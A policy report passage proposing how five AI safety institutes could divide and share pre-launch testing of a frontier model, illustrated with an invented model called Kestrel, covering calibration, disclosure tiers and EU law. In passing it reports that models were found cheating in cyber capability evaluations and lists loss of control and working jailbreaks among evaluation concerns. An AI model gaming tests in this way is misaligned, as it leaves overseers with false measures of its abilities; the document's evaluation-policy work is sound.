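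AI institutes also have no agreed level of acceptable risk. Regulators in older fields disagreed about this too. Finland wanted more spare pumps than France, and the EU banned a food additive that Canada allowed. But reactor regulators could start from the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards, and MDEP published a paper on how to derive detailed safety targets from one overall goal. AI institutes have no comparable starting point, and their measurements are weaker. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current tests often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. Two governments that accept the same level of risk could therefore still disagree about what a test score means.

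Most AI institutes don't issue approvals, so they have none for other institutes to recognize. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists mutual recognition of national risk assessments among the Network's purposes, but notes that the founding statement had no specific follow-up mechanisms. The American order gives the government no authority to approve or block a model launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). UK AISI isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers either, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

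Countries have always imported goods without checking the labour laws under which people made them, which Nicolaidis and Shaffer treat as recognition by default. Most countries now do much the same with AI models, relying on whatever the developer and its home government have done. For them, cooperation would add a review where there was none. The closest precedent is the countries that accept IT security certificates without issuing any, although those countries do get a certificate. Better detection of dangerous abilities would therefore be a more sensible measure of the institutes' success than savings.

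Finally, a few countries host the leading developers. Aviation has a similar imbalance, and the SOG-IS group at first trusted only four European countries' certification bodies to certify smart cards for all its members. But a country that doesn't build airliners can still refuse to certify one, whereas AI models don't need the UK's approval. The United States reversed its September request but had not published its testing framework by mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was therefore unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

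## How the institutes could coordinate the evaluation of a frontier model

AI safety institutes don't issue approvals that their partners could recognize, but they could divide up the tests of a new model, share the results and leave each government to decide how to respond. This would combine joint review with reliance, since each institute would run some of the tests itself and use its partners' findings for the rest.

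The procedure below follows Kestrel, an invented model from an American developer. Five members of the Network take part: the American, British, Canadian and Singaporean institutes and the EU's AI Office. All figures about Kestrel and staff time are illustrative.

### Before the model arrives

The institutes first have to agree which models warrant a coordinated evaluation. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. A rule like that stays useful longer than a fixed threshold for computing power. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and hundreds of models may pass that threshold within a few years.

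That warning comes from the experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The experts wrote the safety rules for 5 to 15 developers. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that these developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The institutes could adopt this list instead of debating which risks to assess.

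One institute then takes the lead on each risk and writes a test plan, months before anyone has seen Kestrel. The plan for cyberattacks might contain 200 tasks, with five attempts at each, and fix the agent's tools, its computing limit and the scoring rules. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* gives two reasons to settle such details early: raising an agent's computing limit changed its measured ability, and the institute found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the British count a cheated task as solved and the Europeans don't, their scores will differ even if the model behaves the same way in both tests.

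Next, all five institutes run 60 of the tasks on an open model. Suppose four of them get scores between 50% and 54%, and the fifth gets 41%. With the same tasks and five attempts at each, a gap that large is hard to explain by chance. The institutes compare logs, as they did when their scores differed in the 2024 pilot, and find that the fifth institute's software had failed to install one of the agent's tools.

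This calibration test also shows whether an institute can do the work, much as watching European inspectors showed the FDA whether they could do theirs. The American and British institutes have already worked together in this way, publishing a joint assessment in July 2026 of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Repeating the calibration once or twice a year should be enough, unless the test plan changes.

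### Four weeks of testing

Kestrel's developer gives the institutes access four weeks before launch. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods. That is 28 calendar days, which just fits into the 30 days that companies are asked to allow under the American executive order, but only if all the institutes start together.

| Risk | Lead institute | Second institute, which repeats a sample |
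|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | US | UK |
| Cyberattacks | UK | EU AI Office |
| Loss of control | Canada | Singapore |
| Manipulation | Singapore | EU AI Office |

Each lead has some relevant experience. Government testers can draw on secret national security information, which matters most for weapons. The UK led the Network's cyber tests, and Singapore has run tests in many languages, which would help in testing for manipulation. According to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, Canada's institute signed a $1 million partnership with UK AISI in 2025 to fund research on alignment, which aims to make models do what people intend.

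The British institute finds that Kestrel solves 118 of the 200 hacking tasks, or 59%. The AI Office repeats 50 of them with its own software and finds that Kestrel solves six that the British institute had recorded as failures. The transcripts show that the British software stopped each attempt after an hour. The limit didn't affect the open model in the calibration test because that model stopped sooner, but Kestrel keeps working for longer. The British institute reruns all 82 failures without the limit, and Kestrel solves another 22, which raises its score to 70%.

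The second institute also adds a few tests of its own, because repeating a badly designed task only repeats the mistake.

Each lead then reports what Kestrel did, how certain the result is and whether the safeguards were on, without declaring the model safe or unsafe. Governments can trust the 70% figure and still disagree about how to respond. Britain might use the report to warn hospitals about the kinds of flaw Kestrel exploits, Canada might ask the developer to begin with a small group of customers, and Singapore might decide that its existing defences are good enough.

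Two months after launch, the developer gives Kestrel a web browser and lets it work longer on each task. The European code treats new tools, further training and extra computing power as possible reasons for a new risk assessment. If the developer makes such a change deliberately and the change could undermine the earlier assessment, it must finish a new one before customers get the changed version. The institutes could use the same triggers but retest only the risks that the change affects. For Kestrel these might be cyberattacks and loss of control, which would mean four evaluations instead of eight.

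Small changes to a model shouldn't need even that. The code relaxes some requirements for a model that scores no higher on short benchmarks than one already assessed, provided there is no other reason to expect more risk. But it is still harder to tell which changes are small with models than with aircraft.

### Eight evaluations instead of twenty

If each of the five institutes tested Kestrel for all four risks, they would do 20 evaluations. If one institute led the evaluation of each risk and another did a partial check, they would do eight, four full and four partial. The work wouldn't fall in exactly the same proportion, because a partial check is smaller than a full evaluation and cooperation takes time.

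Suppose a full evaluation takes 100 staff-days. A check by a second institute takes 40, since that institute has to set up the tests even if it runs only a quarter of them. Each institute also spends 20 days on common methods and calibration, and five days reading the report on each risk it didn't lead.

| Work | Separate testing, staff-days | Divided testing, staff-days |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 4 × 100 = 400 |
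| Partial checks | 0 | 4 × 40 = 160 |
| Common methods and calibration | 0 | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Reading partners' reports | 0 | 16 × 5 = 80 |
| Total | 2,000 | 740 |

The saving is 63% only when compared with a full set of tests, which most governments don't run. For those governments, the main benefit would be covering more risks. An institute with 150 staff-days available could do one full evaluation alone, but it would have no findings on the other three risks. If it divided the work with other institutes, it would get a report on all four.

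The drawback is that each risk gets one full test and a partial check instead of five full tests. A small sample finds widespread faults but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects 10 of the 200 hacking tasks, a random sample of 50 will include at least one affected task about 95% of the time. If it affects only one task, the sample will miss it 75% of the time. The check also adds little if both institutes have the same blind spot, as the calculation for overlapping reviews showed.

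Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that avoiding duplication completely could create a research "monoculture". In a field this young, several institutes should examine some of the same results and methods. An institute that never leads a biological test may also lose the ability to judge one. Jaczko had a similar worry about countries new to nuclear power. Rotating the lead institutes every two years or so would help with both problems, although each new lead would need time to learn the job.

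### Who may see what

Thurnherr and Canada's institute disagree about how much testers should share. Thurnherr sorts information by what would happen if it leaked. Thurnherr says the British and American institutes should freely share evaluation standards, testing software and lessons about running an institute. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and results on models already released. By default, they would not share access to unreleased models or pre-launch test results with the Network, though they might still share these with particular allies.

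The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, makes openness the default, except for dangerous details and some test questions. The institute divides recipients into the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. It counts the Network's members as trusted bodies and would let testers use a secure route to send them even records of successful jailbreaks.

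The procedure for Kestrel needs some of the information that Thurnherr would hold back, because governments can't act before launch on results they receive afterwards. Thurnherr's main objection is that companies would stop cooperating if an institute passed on their secrets, so the institutes should get the developer's consent to the sharing rules before testing starts. They can then use the Canadian idea of different audiences to share results without sharing everything.

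| Tier | Example | Who sees it | Who consents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Settings, scoring rules, how the testers built the tasks | Everyone | The institute that wrote them |
| Summary results | "70% of hacking tasks solved, safeguards off", with the uncertainty | The five governments before launch, the public afterwards | The developer before launch, the lead institute afterwards |
| Transcripts | Every command the agent tried | Lead, second institute and, for flaws it must fix, the developer | The developer and the lead institute |
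| Dangerous details | Weapons questions, working jailbreaks | Lead and second institute; the developer gets the jailbreaks | The lead institute and its government's security authorities, plus the developer for jailbreaks |

Companies already accept tiered disclosure, at least for biology. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests. Agreeing on who decides that a result is too dangerous to share is harder. If the developer could veto a summary after seeing it, it would be tempted to block embarrassing ones. The developer should therefore consent once, to the whole set of rules, and afterwards be able to object only to the disclosure of specific trade secrets.

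The institutes also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that records them could train its next model on them, even by accident. Under the European code, developers may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's test runs without permission. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides.

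### What needs a law

The institutes could start most of this under memoranda. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. In May 2026, UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work on best practice and share research findings. The five institutes could use a similar document to name the leads, set the sharing tiers and agree on what happens if one of them drops out. Each institute would also need its own agreement with the developer, unless all five signed a single one.

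But a memorandum can't give an institute access that the developer refuses. It can't override a secrecy law or oblige any government to act on a partner's findings. It also can't stop another government from asking a company to hold its model back, as the White House did in September 2026.

Governments that want those powers need legislation, but they can start with something more modest than the power to block a release. The FDA's experience suggests two provisions, one that lets an institute send confidential results to foreign partners and another that lets the government use foreign results in its own decisions. Neither would impose new tests on companies. A right to see models before release would be more useful but much harder to pass.

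### A British test in an EU decision

The EU already has a law on access, so the remaining question is whether the AI Office may use another institute's evaluation. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, the AI Office or independent experts appointed by the Commission may conduct evaluations. Neither that article nor the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) mention evaluations by foreign institutes. They don't forbid the AI Office to read a British report or require it to give the report any weight.

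The easiest way to coordinate is through the developer. The European code asks developers to have qualified outside evaluators test for systemic risks. These evaluators need expertise, good security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets, but they don't have to be private or European. Kestrel's developer could presumably count the British test towards this duty. The developer would then have to include any available report from the evaluator in its own report to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

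The Commission might also appoint foreign specialists as its own experts. It can choose them through an open call or procurement procedure, or from its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Experts must be independent of AI companies, and the Commission looks at their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It is unclear whether a foreign government's institute could qualify.

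Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. UK AISI doesn't regulate anyone, so a developer's lawyers could argue that it falls outside this rule. The EU and the UK would benefit from settling this question before they have an urgent result to share.

The AI Office will probably want its own test to support a decision against a company. The Commission can fine developers and, in an urgent case with signs of a breach, temporarily keep a model off the market. A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and receives the documents they cite, with other parties' secrets removed. A report from UK AISI could be a good reason to open an investigation, but the institute may not want its methods in a file that the developer's lawyers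 will scrutinize.

The AI Office could get more access to the model than most institutes do. The Commission may demand the same access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It can also order the developer to stop logging what the testers do. These powers give the other institutes a reason to want the AI Office as a partner.

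### Certified countries, a treaty or private testers

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed instead that an international organization certify whole countries by checking whether each supervises its AI developers properly. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that Trager and colleagues suggested a compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's.

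This resembles the FDA's assessment of European inspectorates and has the same advantage, since the organization would check a few dozen governments instead of every model. The threat to trade would also give countries a strong reason to meet the standard, and the Network can't give them one. But the organization would need an agreed standard for good supervision, and the United States would have to let outsiders judge its system. Certification would also be weak evidence that a particular model is safe, just as the FAA's good reputation was weak evidence that the 737 MAX was safe.

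Other proposals go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an International AI Agency that could grow out of the Network. It would run evaluations, promote access to AI and check that countries followed common rules, and only those that did could import the most advanced chips. The plan could work because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, but building the institutions might take years or decades. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty under which a network of institutes could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable.

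A power to pause would fix the most obvious weakness of the Kestrel procedure, which is that the developer can launch a model despite a bad result. But it is hard to know what evidence should trigger a pause. Scholefield and colleagues discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti would therefore design tests by working backwards from results that would convince policymakers, such as those of a controlled trial with beginners. Others would require developers to show that their models are safe, which would make pausing easier, but today's tests can't prove safety either.

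The institutes could try to answer Righetti's question now, without a treaty, by agreeing before each test what result would worry them. This would make a later agreement on pauses more realistic. The countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 want to move faster than this.

Governments could instead leave the testing to private evaluators. Private firms can often hire faster than governments, and the European code already gives them work. But the developer chooses the evaluator and normally pays it, an arrangement that critics blame for lenient testing by IT security laboratories. The code also lets a developer go ahead without an evaluator if it can't find a qualified one after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, and takes the extra uncertainty into account.

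Private firms also usually lack access to government secrets about weapons and cyberattacks. They would be more useful as contractors to the lead institutes. Singapore could hire a firm to test Kestrel for manipulation in several languages, choose the method itself and ensure that none of the funding comes from the developer.

### Weak members and leaks

When one institute leads an evaluation for five governments, its mistakes affect all five. The calibration test should keep out institutes that can't yet run the tests, but passing on hacking tasks doesn't show that an institute can test for biological risks. Approval should therefore cover one risk at a time, like the FDA's limited recognition of Slovakia's inspectorate. Newer members could begin as second institutes. UK AISI already publishes much of its testing software to make it easier for others to run tests.

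Even strong institutes sometimes have to stop testing. If UK AISI had to pause its cyber tests again, as it did for two months in 2026, the AI Office would have to take over the lead on evaluating cyberattack risks, which it could do only with enough staff. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter recommended 100 people for the office's AI safety unit.

Every additional partner also makes a leak more likely. If each institute has a 2% chance of leaking a given secret in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 18% with ten members, 10% with five and 4% with two. This is why only the lead and the second institute should receive the most dangerous details. Even 4% may be too high for some weapons data. The American institute should then keep the questions to itself and tell the British institute only how it built them. The British institute would have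 to write its own questions, which would cost more but provide a better check.

### American consent and the launch date

The procedure depends on the United States for access to Kestrel and for the weapons tests. CAISI is small, so the British institute would need to be ready to lead the weapons tests. Access is harder to replace. The five institutes could write into their agreement with the developer that they all start testing on the same day, but another White House request would probably override it.

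EU law offers some protection, because a developer that wants European customers has to answer the AI Office once its model is on the market. But the European code lets developers redact their reports to the AI Office where national security laws require it, so a formal American order could keep the findings that other governments most want out of those reports. The institutes can spread the testing across five countries, but developers based in the United States would still be subject to such orders.

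Timing is a more manageable problem. The Network took 20 months from its first meeting to finish its first guidance, and a developer may release several models in that time. The institutes therefore can't negotiate a new plan for each model. They should use the latest agreed plan, even if slightly out of date, and improve it afterwards.

The institutes should also report in stages. The quick automated tests of Kestrel could be ready after two weeks, and the slower ones in week four. If a rival's launch pushes the developer to release Kestrel in week three, governments will already have the early results, and the institutes can finish the rest on the public version. Hospitals would get the full list of flaws a little late, but probably still before most criminals learned to use the model well.
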